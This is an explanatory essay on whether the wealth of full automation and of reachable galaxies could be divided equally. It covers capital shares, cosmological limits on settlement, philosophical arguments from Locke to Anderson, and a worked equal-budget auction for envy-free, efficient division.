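# Equal shares of the wealth created by advanced AI, and whether inequality would return under free trade

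## What would be divided, and what "equal" can mean

Proposals to share the wealth created by advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are based on a prediction that income will shift from workers to owners. Most people today live mainly on their wages. If machines come to do their work, the money that now pays those wages will go to whoever owns the machines, the energy that runs them and the land they stand on, and in the long run to whoever owns the planets and stars that machines could reach. Several writers have suggested giving every person an equal share. Others reply that equal shares would not last, because people would trade them, some would save more than others or have better luck, and children would inherit. The two open questions are how anyone could hand out equal shares of such things and whether the shares would stay equal.

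### Why income would follow ownership

Economists divide a country's income between workers and the owners of capital. Capital means everything productive except human labour, including machines, computers, buildings, robots and, in the broad sense of the word, land. The capital share is the fraction of all income that goes to its owners. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after automation, Trammell and Patel (2025) put this share at 20 to 40 per cent for most of the developed world's history. It has lately reached 44 per cent in American business outside farming, though it is lower for the US economy as a whole.

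Under full automation, machines can do all paid work at least as well and as cheaply as people. Trammell and Patel use a slightly looser condition, in which capital is abundant and machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still have jobs, and might even earn high wages, but production would no longer depend on them. Trammell and Patel expect capital's share of income to approach 100 per cent.

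If the capital share of income is 30 per cent, someone who earns the average wage and owns no capital has 70 per cent of the average income, which is tolerable. If the capital share rises to 100 per cent, the same person has no income, however rich the country has become.

So the distribution of capital starts to matter far more than the distribution of pay, and capital is much more unequal. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which for income is the average gap between all possible pairs of people, divided by twice the average income. It is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give the United States a coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets,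 the income coefficient would rise to match the wealth coefficient, about 0.75. The highest income coefficient ever recorded for a country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

But people do not hold the same mix of assets. The poorer half of Americans keep about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or electricity. The gains would go to companies. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans owned 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares in American hands, the next 9 per cent owned 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent owned 6 per cent, and the bottom half owned 1 per cent. If everyone within each group held the same amount, the Gini coefficient for shareholding would be 0.90. That figure is a floor, because averaging the holdings within a group can never raise the coefficient. Trammell and Patel hesitate to call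 it one, but they are surely right that the true figure is well above it. The young private firms that may gain most from AI are not on the stock market, so they have even fewer owners.

Wealth is no more evenly divided in the world as a whole. According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of people own three-quarters of all wealth and the poorest half own 2 per cent. Income is less unequal. The top tenth receive 53 per cent of it and the bottom half 8 per cent, according to Storyboard18's *World’s richest 10% take over half of global income* (2026), a news summary of the same research. Fewer than 60,000 people own three times as much wealth as the poorest half of humanity combined. Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) reports that their average wealth is almost €1 billion, compared with about €6,500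 for a person in the bottom half.

These figures show who would collect the income if full automation arrived today and nobody intervened. Ownership could shift a good deal before it arrives, if it does.

### How much lies within reach

Most of what anyone might eventually own is not on Earth. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use. It is finite because space is expanding at an accelerating rate. A distant galaxy gets farther away while a traveller is on the way to it, and past a certain distance, the gap grows too fast for even light to cross.

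The philosopher Toby Ord calculates that limit in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Light that leaves Earth today can reach only the galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. Ord multiplies the volume of that sphere by the estimated density of galaxies and gets around 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. They contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. More than 95 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can see today lie outside the sphere. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the boundary in the same place and notes that most of the galaxies in the Hubble Space Telescope's deepest images are already past it. An earlier calculation, *A Map of the Universe*, sets the limit slightly closer and estimates that signals from Earth will never pass more than about 2 × 10²¹ stars, near the bottom of Ord's range.

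Dividing 20 billion galaxies equally among some 8 billion living people gives each person 2.5. This is an imprecise measure of a share, because galaxies vary enormously and most are smaller than the Milky Way. A share measured by mass is about the same, since the ordinary matter within reach amounts, very roughly, to that of 20 billion Milky Ways, but much of it is gas so thin that people may never gather it. A share of the starlight would be smaller, about an eighth of the Milky Way's output, because Ord's figures put the power output of the whole reachable region at about a billion times the Milky Way's.

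The speed of travel matters even more. A ship moving at a constant fraction of light speed can reach that fraction of the distance light can, and volume grows with the cube of distance, so at a tenth of light speed only a thousandth of the endowment is within range. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, count only bright galaxies and assume that probes coast after launch. They find 4.13 billion galaxies within reach at 99 per cent of light speed, 762 million at 80 per cent and 116 million at 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, about seventy people would share each galaxy.

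All of this assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which a constant "dark energy" drives the expansion. Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on the model, and a universe whose expansion did not keep accelerating would have no such edge. The figures also assume that no other civilization is competing for the same resources. Only the order of magnitude matters for dividing things up, and on almost any of these figures an equal share is enormous by present standards.

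### Why the first settlers might take nearly all of it

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that space could be settled quickly, rather than star by star over generations with plenty left for later arrivals. Their plan begins with self-copying machines on Mercury, which mine the planet and turn it into solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The collectors power more mining, so the work speeds up and uses up the planet in about 31 years. The collectors then power a launcher that fires small probes straight at every reachable galaxy, with spares in case of collisions. Each probe lands, copies itself, and sends its copies to nearby stars. There is no reason to go in stages, because a probe takes no more energy to launch to a far galaxy than to a near one. All the launches together would use at most about six hours of the Sun's output.

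The six-hour figure depends on an optimistic working payload of 30 grams per probe. With a payload of 500 tonnes, the weight of a conservative design from 1980, the launches would need between 754 and 11,400 years of the Sun's output, depending on the type of rocket. That would be much harder for any government to fund, though the time is still short compared with the journeys. Nobody can build either version today, but known physics permits a single, nearly simultaneous grab, and anyone who launched later at the same speed would arrive second everywhere.

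Settlers who arrive second could get nothing if the first can hold what they have taken. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, from the research group Forethought, considers the case in which defence is easier than attack, so that the settlers of each star or galaxy can keep their neighbours out. Without rules, people would then have reason to race to claim as much as they could, perhaps burning up a good part of the resources to make their probes go faster. An earlier essay in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) describes a similar danger within the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as falls on the Earth, and a country or company that seized the solar system's unowned resources could turn a brief technical lead into a permanent one without fighting anybody.

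There is no physical reason to hurry. Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, but that is one part in 5 billion of the total, and Ord estimates that waiting 50 million years would put about 1 per cent out of reach. If everyone waited, there would be ample time to argue about shares. But somebody might not wait, so people who care about the division want to settle it before the first launch.

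### Equal in what, and for how long

Suppose that everyone did agree to an equal division. They could still mean quite different things by it.

They might mean an equal physical amount: 2.5 galaxies each, or the same number of stars, or the same mass. The choice of unit changes who gets what, as the figures for mass and starlight suggest, but distance is a bigger problem. A settler who travels at nearly the speed of light to a galaxy halfway to the edge has used up half of the distance that light can still cover, and a message home needs the other half. No message from further out ever reaches home. Half the radius encloses only an eighth of the volume. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) explains that, as a result, when settlers spread at close to light speed, those in seven-eighths of the space they finally occupy can never signal the home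 galaxy. Ord counts about 2 billion galaxies within the halfway distance, or one for every four people now alive.

Two shares that match star for star can be worth very different amounts to the same owner, depending on where the stars are. Some galaxies are so far away that nothing from them, not even news, could ever reach Earth. Someone who means to stay on Earth would get nothing from owning one, though someone who wants to found a new society far from everyone else may not mind the distance.

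Under equal market value, every person's holding would fetch the same price, so one person might have a single small galaxy nearby and another a great many remote ones. This allows for differences in distance, size and taste, but it requires market prices, and nobody has sold a galaxy yet. Guesses at what an average one would fetch can differ by a factor of a hundred. Prices also depend on who has money to bid, so if people bid with their current wealth, the prices will reflect what the rich want.

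Equal income means that each person receives the same flow of money, whoever owns the assets behind it. The World Inequality Lab calculates that today's world income, split evenly, would come to about €1,200 a month per person. A state could own all the capital and still pay everyone an equal income, and some people would count that as equality. Trammell and Patel see reason to spread ownership itself because control over production carries political power, and a person who lives on a payment depends on whoever makes it. Conversely, equal ownership can leave people with no income for a very long time. Reaching the nearer half of the galaxies in the endowment takes up to 30 billion years, even at the speed of light.

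Equality can also mean equality at the start or equality at all times. Equality at the start means one fair division, after which people do as they like with their shares. Equality at all times means that holdings or incomes must still match a century or a million years later. Much of the dispute over dividing up space comes from people who want equality at all times and suspect that they are being offered only equality at the start. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critique of a scenario called AI 2040, objects to a future in which some people buy up other people's galaxies until the wealth gaps from before advanced AI become permanent gaps in ownership of the cosmos. The poor in that future are rich by the standards of 2026. The critic grants this and would be grateful for that future as a whole, but still refuses to accept a permanent underclass as part of it.

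How hard it is to maintain equality depends on what is being kept equal. Equal amounts last as long as nobody is allowed to sell or give away a share and no new people claim one. Equal incomes last as long as somebody keeps making the payments. Equal market value is the most fragile, because prices change even when nobody trades. If people come to value remote galaxies less, the owners of those galaxies become poorer.

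## Arguments for an equal start and for lasting equality

Keeping shares equal would take constant effort, so supporters have to explain what is wrong with unequal shares. Philosophers have offered four main reasons. Nobody made natural resources. The same amount of extra wealth benefits a rich person less than a poor one. People who did not know their future place in society would agree to share equally. The usual defences of inequality, that it rewards and encourages work, weaken once machines do the work. Some of these reasons support only an equal start, while others would also justify stepping in later.

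### Nobody made the stars

Most arguments about who may own nature go back to the English philosopher John Locke. His *Second Treatise* (1689) starts from the premises that God gave the earth to mankind in common and that each person owns their own body and labour. Someone who gathers acorns mixes their labour with them and so comes to own them. Locke argues that this doesn't require everyone else's consent, because people would starve while they waited for it. The gatherer must leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition philosophers call the Lockean proviso. Someone who drinks from a river meets this condition because there is plenty of water left for others. The gatherer must also take no more than they can use before it spoils.

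Space resembles the river only if people take it slowly. Even with twenty billion galaxies to take, a single round of launches like the one Armstrong and Sandberg describe could leave nothing as good for anybody else. The rule against waste might also apply, because a star burns its fuel whether or not anyone uses the light, much as fruit rots on the ground.

Although Locke's theory starts from common ownership, it allows holdings to become very unequal through trade. Once people accept money, a farmer can sell surplus crops for gold, which does not spoil, and can therefore own more land than one family could use. Locke argued that by using money, people had tacitly agreed to a "disproportionate and unequal Possession of the Earth".

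The revolutionary writer Thomas Paine started from the same premise and asked for compensation. In *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96, he distinguished natural property, such as earth, air and water, from property that people make. In his view, a farmer owned the improvements to a field but not the land itself. Because the two can't be separated, Paine let the farmer keep both and pay a "ground-rent" to the community. He proposed collecting it as a tenth of each estate at death, and more when the heirs were distant relatives. The fund would pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. Rich and poor would receive the same amounts, because Paine saw the money as compensation for a lost inheritance, not as charity.

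Paine thought it impossible to equalise the property that people make, because they contribute unequally to making it. Full automation would undercut that reason, since everyone would contribute about equally little. Paine also argued that people owe society part of everything they own, not only land, except what they make with their own hands. His reason was that a man given a whole continent but no society could not become rich.

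The American reformer Henry George put the argument about nature in its strictest form in *The Injustice of Private Property in Land*, a chapter of *Progress and Poverty* (1879):

1. People own themselves, and therefore own what their labour produces.
2. Ownership has no other rightful source.
3. Nobody produced the land, so nobody can rightfully own it.
4. Everyone who is born has an equal right to use it.

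George rejected the claim that land belongs to whoever gets there first. He argued that the first guest at a banquet may not turn back all the chairs and make the others bargain for food, and that a railway passenger may spread his bags over the empty seats only until other passengers get on. Both comparisons fit the owners of the first space probes fairly well. George would have let settlers keep their land undisturbed as long as they paid the community rent equal to the land's advantage over the best land still free to take. Under this rule, the owner of a galaxy would owe nothing while equally good galaxies remained unclaimed, and more and more as they ran out.

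George's argument also requires more than an equal start. He wrote that the living could not sign away their descendants' rights, even if everyone alive agreed. By this reasoning, giving people alive today permanent titles to shares of the cosmos would wrong everyone born later.

The philosopher Hillel Steiner turned the idea into a theory about money. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, points out that people make things only out of other things, so every title to a manufactured object depends on a title to some natural resource and can be no more valid than that title. A company's claim to its robots is then only as good as its claim to the ore and energy that went into them. Where everything already has an owner, Steiner reads the Lockean proviso as giving each person an equal share of the value of natural resources. Owners pay that value into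 a global fund, and everyone draws the same amount. The fund could pay a regular income, but a capital grant lets people decide how much to save and how much to risk. Steiner (1987), in *Capitalism, justice and equal starts*, describes the grant as a single payment on reaching adulthood, which is one of the purest versions of an equal start that anyone has proposed.

Philosophers call this position left-libertarianism. It combines full self-ownership with an equal claim on natural resources, which its supporters find in Locke's proviso (Fried 2015, *Left Libertarianism*). They disagree about what the claim amounts to. The possibilities Otsuka lists include letting everyone use natural resources but nobody own them, requiring majority approval for each use, and letting anyone take what they like if they pay the others their share of its market value. The two sides in *Left-Libertarianism and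 Global Justice*, a jointly written work, both want a global fund, but one would divide it equally and the other would spend it on giving everyone the same chance of a good life.

The step from equal claims to equal shares is the doubtful one. If nobody has a better claim to a star than anyone else, it could be that everyone has an equal claim or that nobody has any. *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* includes a contribution that takes the second view and puts the burden of proof on those who believe in an original equal right to the earth.

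The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse takes a position in between. In Risse and Tessitore's *EIA Interview* (2010), he says that the earth, minus whatever people have added to it, is simply there. Nobody has a special claim to it and everybody needs it, so people's claims must be symmetrical. But he compares the earth to the old Cambridge common, where any citizen of the town could graze cattle but none had a private plot. *On Collective Ownership of the Earth* (2014), a commentary on Risse's work, shows that this guarantees little. Before there are property laws, people only have to leave alone what others are using to meet their basic needs. Someone who fences off more may defend it, but others may also take it. Applied to space, this view would give everyone a right to enough energy to live on, but no natural right to 2.5 galaxies.

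Abizadeh (2013), in *A Critique of the “Common Ownership of the Earth” Thesis*, objects that a right to meet one's needs is hardly ownership, because it limits any fair system of property, whoever owns the earth. Abizadeh does not find equal division compelling either, but thinks Risse dismisses it for a bad reason, that nobody can measure the value of all resources on one scale. Abizadeh replies that people can often tell that one division is more equal than another without such a scale. That seems right, since a thousand galaxies are clearly more than one even if nobody can price a galaxy exactly. Brown, in *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, proposes money as the scale.

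The appeal to nature is strongest where nobody has yet done anything, as in most of space. It rules out a privileged claim for the first arrivals, but it doesn't justify equal shares without a further premise.

### Another galaxy, another year

Economists usually assume that each extra unit of wealth is worth less to its owner than the one before. A hungry person gains more from a meal than a rich person loses by paying for it. If people benefit roughly equally from the same amount of wealth, and sharing does not reduce the total, their combined wellbeing is greatest when everyone has the same amount.

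A common formula sets wellbeing equal to the logarithm of wealth, so the value of a little more wealth is 1 divided by what the person already has. The same small gain would then benefit someone who owns 1,000 galaxies a thousandth as much as someone who owns one. This is true however and whenever the gap arose, so it is a reason to keep correcting inequality for as long as it lasts, unlike Steiner's argument for a single payment.

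But the critic of the AI 2040 scenario argues that a large holding in space can provide a longer life as well as more luxury. Living things and computers run on usable energy, and 1,000 galaxies contain about a thousand times as much of it as one. Extra years of life may always be worth having, even though a bigger mansion soon stops adding much. On this view, a person with one galaxy will live about a thousandth as long as a neighbour with a thousand, because of how wealth happened to be spread in the decade when advanced AI arrived.

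This makes inequality look much worse, but it also defeats the argument from diminishing value. If wellbeing rises in proportion to years lived, and years lived in proportion to galaxies owned, then 1,000 galaxies support the same total wellbeing whether 1,000 people share them or one person owns them all. Someone who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer sharing. The objection must instead be that it is unfair for some people to lose almost all of the life they could have had, through no fault of their own.

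A holding a thousand times larger would probably give its owner less than a thousand times as much life. One reason is distance. Of 1,000 galaxies scattered evenly through the reachable region, only the 125 or so within the halfway distance could ever send anything home, and transport would use up part of the cargo. The owner could move outward or send copies, but it is unclear whether a copy's years lengthen the owner's own life. People may also care less about remote years. Someone who discounts the future by 1 per cent a year gets over 99.99 per cent of the value of an endless life from its first thousand years, though many philosophers think such discounting irrational. But even a tenfold difference in length of life is hard to dismiss as a difference in luxuries.

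### What people would choose without knowing their place

The American philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked what rules people would accept behind a "veil of ignorance", where they did not know who they were going to be. A rule is fair, on this view, if people would agree to it when none of them could bend it in their own favour. Nobody behind the veil knows, for example, whether they will own half of an AI company or nothing. Rawls argued that people in that position would start from equal shares and depart from them only where doing so benefited the worst off. He expected considerable inequality to pass this test, because high pay encourages effort and skill that benefit everyone. If machines supplied all the effort and skill, much less inequality would pass the test.

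The economist John Harsanyi thought the people choosing rules behind Rawls's veil of ignorance were too cautious. He argued that they should treat every position as equally likely and pick the rules with the highest average wellbeing. If extra wealth is worth less the more someone has, they will still lean towards equality. But if 1,000 galaxies support 1,000 times as much life as one, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 galaxies is worth exactly as much to them as one galaxy for certain. So the veil supports equal shares only if extra wealth has diminishing value or the choosers are quite cautious.

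Risse and Abizadeh disagree about what the choosers would want if they thought of themselves as joint owners of the earth. Risse expects them to guarantee only basic needs. Abizadeh answers that joint owners own the earth equally and each could veto the deal, so they would have the same reasons as Rawls's choosers to protect themselves against inequality even once basic needs are met. Abizadeh's account of how people with a veto would behave is more convincing, but it does not settle whether the choosers are joint owners.

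### When nobody earns it

Defenders of unequal incomes today usually argue that people who work harder or better deserve more, and that the prospect of earning more motivates them to do so. Locke attributed nine-tenths of useful products to labour, and in most cases ninety-nine hundredths. Under full automation, human labour would add almost nothing, so people could claim to have earned very little.

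The owner of a mining robot could reply that the robot's work counts as the owner's, just as Locke says that the turf his servant has cut belongs to him. But then the owner's claim depends on how they got the robot. Someone who bought it with savings from forty years of wages can reasonably claim to deserve it, while someone who inherited it cannot. Steiner observes that people readily let a singer keep the rewards of self-imposed practice, but hesitate a little if the rewards come from lessons the singer's parents arranged, and a lot if they come from a voice that is due to lucky genes. A fortune in AI shares probably also comes from a mix of the owner's effort, the parents' help and luck. *Brute Luck Equality and Desert* argues that any plausible theory of desert is compatible with cancelling out the unequal effects of luck, so people who believe in desert need not defend the part of the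 fortune that came from luck.

Incentives would still matter to some extent. People would not need a reward for working, but someone would still have to decide to reinvest income instead of consuming it. If a government made all holdings equal again every January, nobody would gain by saving. This is an objection to repeated equalisation, but it has almost no force against an equal start.

### The case against equal shares

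Some people came by what they own honestly. If two workers earned the same wage, and one saved for decades while the other spent everything, an equal division of all capital would take from the saver to pay the spender. Paine defended the rights of present owners to the part that was theirs, and asked only for the rent on the rest. George, by contrast, traced existing land titles back to conquest and saw no injustice in cancelling them. Shares in AI companies are a mixed case, because investors paid for them and bore the risk, but the companies use energy and raw materials that no investor made. Nobody yet owns other galaxies, so existing entitlements are a good reason to treat the wealth of Earth and the wealth of space differently.

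Some egalitarians reject equal shares because they do too little to reduce inequality. *Natural Resources*, a paper in political philosophy, argues that natural wealth is only one of the things people receive without earning them, along with talents, a useful native language and their parents' money. Equal shares of natural wealth would give the rich as much as the poor, and could require Nigeria, which has plenty of resources and many poor people, to pay Switzerland. A person with a debilitating illness may need more than an equal share just to live as well as others. The paper proposes meeting everyone's basic needs first, then spending what is left wherever it would reduce overall inequality most.

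*Natural Resources* makes a strong case against equal shares of oil money. That case is weaker against shares so large that people's other wealth hardly matters. A billionaire and a pauper who each have 2.5 galaxies are almost equally rich, as long as the billionaire cannot use the billion to buy the pauper's galaxies cheaply.

Other philosophers doubt that equality matters at all. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters morally is whether everyone has enough. Paine came close to this when he wrote that he did not care how rich some people were, as long as nobody was miserable because of it. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a comic version of the argument in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, addressed to well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear ending up in a "permanent underclass". He tells them they would be fine even if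 a few oligarchs took everything, because Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, and each of them could expect at least a moon in one of his galaxies.

Giving everyone enough would take a tiny share of the available resources, since one star each for 8 billion people comes to less than one in 100 billion of the stars within reach. The principle that everyone should have enough therefore leaves almost entirely open who should own the other stars. It is also hard to say how much is enough if more energy continues to mean more life. The critic of AI 2040 points out that poor people in rich countries live far better than the poor of past centuries but still die of poverty, for example when treatable illnesses go untreated. And a person who receives a moon as a gift from Amodei depends on his goodwill.

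The last objection is that equal shares would waste resources. A remote galaxy is useless to an owner who stays on Earth, while someone else might fill it with happy people. The obvious remedy is to let owners sell. The critic of AI 2040, who would forbid sales, expects nearly everyone to find some use for a share, if only by having machines mine it and send the output home. That works for the nearer galaxies but not for most of the others. Waste is therefore a serious objection to equal shares if nobody may sell them. If people can sell, the objection mostly goes away, and the remaining question is whether the resulting inequality is unjust.

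### Inequality that comes from fair trade

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that inequality is not unjust if it arises through free exchange from a just starting point. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) asks the reader to begin with whatever distribution he or she thinks just, which could be equal shares for all. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket. Over a season a million people come to watch, and Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Nozick saw no injustice in this, because the fans were entitled to spend their money and the people who stayed at home still have all that they had before. To keep holdings equal, he argued, a government would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the money back, and so interfere continually with people's lives.

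The example also applies to space. If a billion people each owned 2.5 galaxies and gave a hundredth of their share to the same favourite musician, the musician would receive 25 million galaxies. This could happen even with full automation, because people might still pay to see a human perform.

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, replied in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1977) that the fans agreed only to pay for a game. Some might have kept their quarters if they had thought about living in a society with one very rich man in it. The people who stayed at home also lose something, because what they can do with what they own depends on how much others own. A rich man can outbid them and gain power over them. Their children will be born into this society without having agreed to it. Cohen also denied that interference always reduces freedom. Private property stops everyone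 but the owner from using a thing, so a rule that limits large fortunes may protect more freedom than it takes away.

Cohen's reply shows that a chain of voluntary deals can end badly for people who took no part in them, though it does not make every inequality from trade unjust. A musician with three galaxies, for example, harms nobody. The worry about outsiders is much greater for permanent titles to galaxies, which would bind every later generation, than for one season's ticket money. Nozick conceded part of the point when he wrote that nobody may buy up all the drinking water in a desert and charge whatever he likes.

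Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, judged inequalities by their origin. In a 1981 essay on equality of resources, he imagined people dividing goods at an auction in which all have the same amount to spend, and asked which later differences would be fair. He distinguished "option luck", the outcome of a gamble that a person chose to take, such as buying a share that goes up, from "brute luck", the outcome of a risk that nobody chose, such as being hit by a meteorite. He let the results of option luck stand but wanted people compensated for bad brute luck, roughly as if they had all been able to insure against it beforehand. This distinction gave rise to a wider school of thought, luck egalitarianism, which according to *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) accepts only inequalities for which people are themselves responsible.

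Dworkin also argued against stopping at an equal start. If fairness requires equal shares on the first day, the same reason should apply later, when differences in talent or brute luck have made the shares unequal. And if people may fairly keep whatever they can get later, they should be free to do so on the first day too. Steiner's scheme faces this objection because it stops people from leaving estates at death but lets them give away as much as they like while alive. As *Natural Resources* notes, a child can still become rich through luck alone.

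The line between choice and luck is hard to draw in practice. If a woman sells her galaxies to fund a risky venture and it fails, her loss is option luck because she chose the risk, but the same loss is brute luck for her children, who did not. Over many generations, nearly all inequality becomes brute luck for the people living with it, so a consistent luck egalitarian would have to keep correcting it.

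Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and build a society whose members deal with each other as equals, rather than focus on luck. She accuses luck egalitarians of abandoning the imprudent, such as an uninsured driver who causes an accident and needs medical care. She would guarantee everyone, for life, whatever they need to function as an equal citizen, and nobody could gamble or sign that guarantee away. Above that level, she accepts unequal wealth as long as the rich cannot dominate the rest. According to Cato Unbound's *Anderson on Economic Inequality, Domination, and Stigmatization* (2009), which sums up a debate she took part in, she still regards economic inequality as a problem, though she finds its causes more troubling than the inequality itself.

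For anyone who shares her view, the number of galaxies a person owns matters less than what that person can do to others with them. A neighbour with a thousand galaxies is no threat if defence in space is easy and laws bind rich and poor alike, but even a small difference in holdings could be dangerous if the richer neighbour controls the machines that enforce the laws.

The table compares how these views judge inequality that arises after an equal start.

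| View | From saving | From luck | From inheritance | From power over others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Just | Just | Just, as a gift | Just unless it involves force, fraud or cornering something essential |
| Steiner | Just | Luck of nature is shared; chosen risks stand | Gifts in life are just; estates left at death are not | Unjust if it rests on more than an equal share of nature |
| Dworkin | Just | Just if chosen, unjust if not | Largely unjust, since heirs did not choose their parents | A separate matter of political equality |
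| Cohen | Acceptable unless it gives savers power over others | Unjust if not chosen | Unjust | Unjust |
| Anderson | Acceptable | Acceptable above a lifelong guarantee | Acceptable unless it creates a ruling class | Unjust |
| Sufficiency | Acceptable if all have enough | Acceptable if all have enough | Acceptable if all have enough | Unjust if it leaves anyone without enough |

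## How to give equal shares of things that differ

Equal division would be easy if everything worth owning were one uniform substance. Mazor (2022), in *On environmental justice, Part II*, imagines two people dividing 200 units of manna, an all-purpose resource that they can turn into other goods. An equal division gives each of them 100. But people want nearby galaxies, distant galaxies, land on Earth and computing power in different proportions. An organiser could still divide every item equally, but each person would then own an eight-billionth of every galaxy, field and data centre, including the many they had no use for.

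Economists worked out a better method in the 1960s and 1970s, which gives people equal budgets and lets them choose.

### Equal budgets

The method resembles an auction with play money:

1. An organiser lists everything up for division and gives each person the same number of tokens. Tokens have no other use, so nobody gains by keeping any.
2. The organiser announces a price for each item.
3. Each person names the bundle they like best among those they can afford.
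4. If people ask for more of an item than there is, the organiser raises its price. If some would go unsold, the organiser lowers it.
5. The organiser repeats the last three steps until demand equals supply for every item. Everyone then gets the bundle they named at the final prices.

Economists call the outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Nobody has to judge whether one person enjoys a galaxy more than another does, because people compare bundles only by their own tastes. Thomson's survey *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007) gives conditions under which equilibrium prices exist. The goods must be finely divisible, people must prefer more to less, and anyone who likes two bundles equally must like a mixture of them at least as much. The last condition fails for a person who would be equally happy to live in either of two galaxies but would hate to split their home between them.

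### Three people and ten galaxies

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have to divide one nearby galaxy and nine distant ones. The distant ones are all alike, and any galaxy can be split. Ana plans to stay on Earth and values the nearby galaxy as much as 20 distant ones. Ben values it as much as 6 distant ones. Cleo wants to found a society far from everyone and places no value on the nearby galaxy. Each person has 100 tokens.

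The organiser might begin by charging 30 tokens for every galaxy. Ana and Ben would both spend everything on the nearby one, and their 200 tokens would pay for it more than six times over. Cleo would buy 3⅓ distant galaxies, and the rest would go unsold. So the organiser has to raise the price of the nearby galaxy and lower the price of the others. If the organiser overshoots and charges 200 tokens for the nearby galaxy and 11 for each distant one, Ben switches to distant galaxies. He and Cleo together then ask for about 18 of them, and half of the nearby galaxy goes unsold.

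The right prices lie in between, where Ben is willing to buy some of each. He is willing when the nearby galaxy costs exactly six times as much as a distant one. If a distant galaxy costs q tokens, the nearby one costs 6q, and everything together must cost the 300 tokens that the three people have:

6q + 9q = 300, so q = 20.

The nearby galaxy therefore costs 120 tokens and each distant one costs 20. Ana spends her 100 tokens on five-sixths of the nearby galaxy, and Cleo spends hers on five distant ones. The remaining sixth of the nearby galaxy costs 20 tokens and the four remaining distant ones cost 80, so Ben can buy them all with exactly his 100 tokens.

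The table gives the value of each bundle to each person, measured in distant galaxies. The bottom row is for comparison.

| Bundle | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Value to Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's: 5/6 of the nearby galaxy | 16.7 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben's: 1/6 of the nearby galaxy and 4 distant ones | 7.3 | 5 | 4 |
| Cleo's: 5 distant galaxies | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A third of everything | 9.7 | 5 | 3 |

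Nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. Ana values her bundle over 70 per cent more than she would value a third of everything, Cleo values hers two-thirds more, and Ben values the two equally.

These tastes are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, show that when people with such tastes divide goods, the method gives a single answer, the division that maximises the product of everybody's valuations. A computer can therefore find it directly, without rounds of bidding. When people divide burdens, the same method can give many answers with sharply different consequences, which would matter if the shares came with duties such as guarding a frontier.

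### No envy and no waste

An allocation is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. Formally, uᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xⱼ) for every pair of people i and j, where uᵢ(xⱼ) is the value that person i places on person j's bundle. The economist Duncan Foley proposed this test in 1967. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other division of the same goods would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (Varian, 1974) is the classic treatment of the two ideas together.

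Equal budgets produce both, and the proof is short. Ana has as many tokens as Ben and pays the same prices, so she could have bought his bundle. She chose her own, so she likes it at least as much as his. The same is true of any other pair, so nobody envies anyone else's bundle.

To see that the division is efficient, suppose another division made Ana better off and nobody worse off. Ana's new bundle must cost more than 100 tokens, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's must cost at least 100, because anyone who liked a cheaper bundle as much as their own could have bought it and spent the leftover tokens on something extra. The new bundles together would then cost more than 300 tokens. But they contain the same galaxies as before, which cost exactly 300, so no such division exists.

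Either property is easy to achieve alone. Giving each person a third of everything is envy-free but not Pareto efficient, because Ana and Cleo would both gain by swapping. Giving Ana all ten galaxies is Pareto efficient, since any change would make her worse off, but it is not envy-free.

A small group can usually find several divisions that pass both tests, no envy and no waste. Thomson reports that when a very large number of people have smoothly varying tastes, the divisions that pass are almost exactly those that equal budgets produce. This is a strong argument for tokens if eight billion people are to share, because the organiser has hardly any other way to pass both tests.

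Thomson's main reservation about envy-freeness is that when people differ in how productive they are, there may be no division of goods and labour that is both envy-free and efficient. Full automation would remove this difficulty.

### Dworkin's desert island

In Dworkin's version of the auction, shipwreck survivors wash up on an uninhabited island with plenty of resources. They agree that none of them has a prior claim to these resources, and each takes an equal number of clamshells to bid with. The auctioneer proposes lots, which anyone may ask to have split, and adjusts the prices until every lot has exactly one buyer. If somebody then wants to bid differently, the auction starts again. The final result should satisfy what Dworkin called the envy test, which comes from Foley. A journal's *Editors' Note* observes that Dworkin's ideal relies heavily on the work of Foley and Varian.

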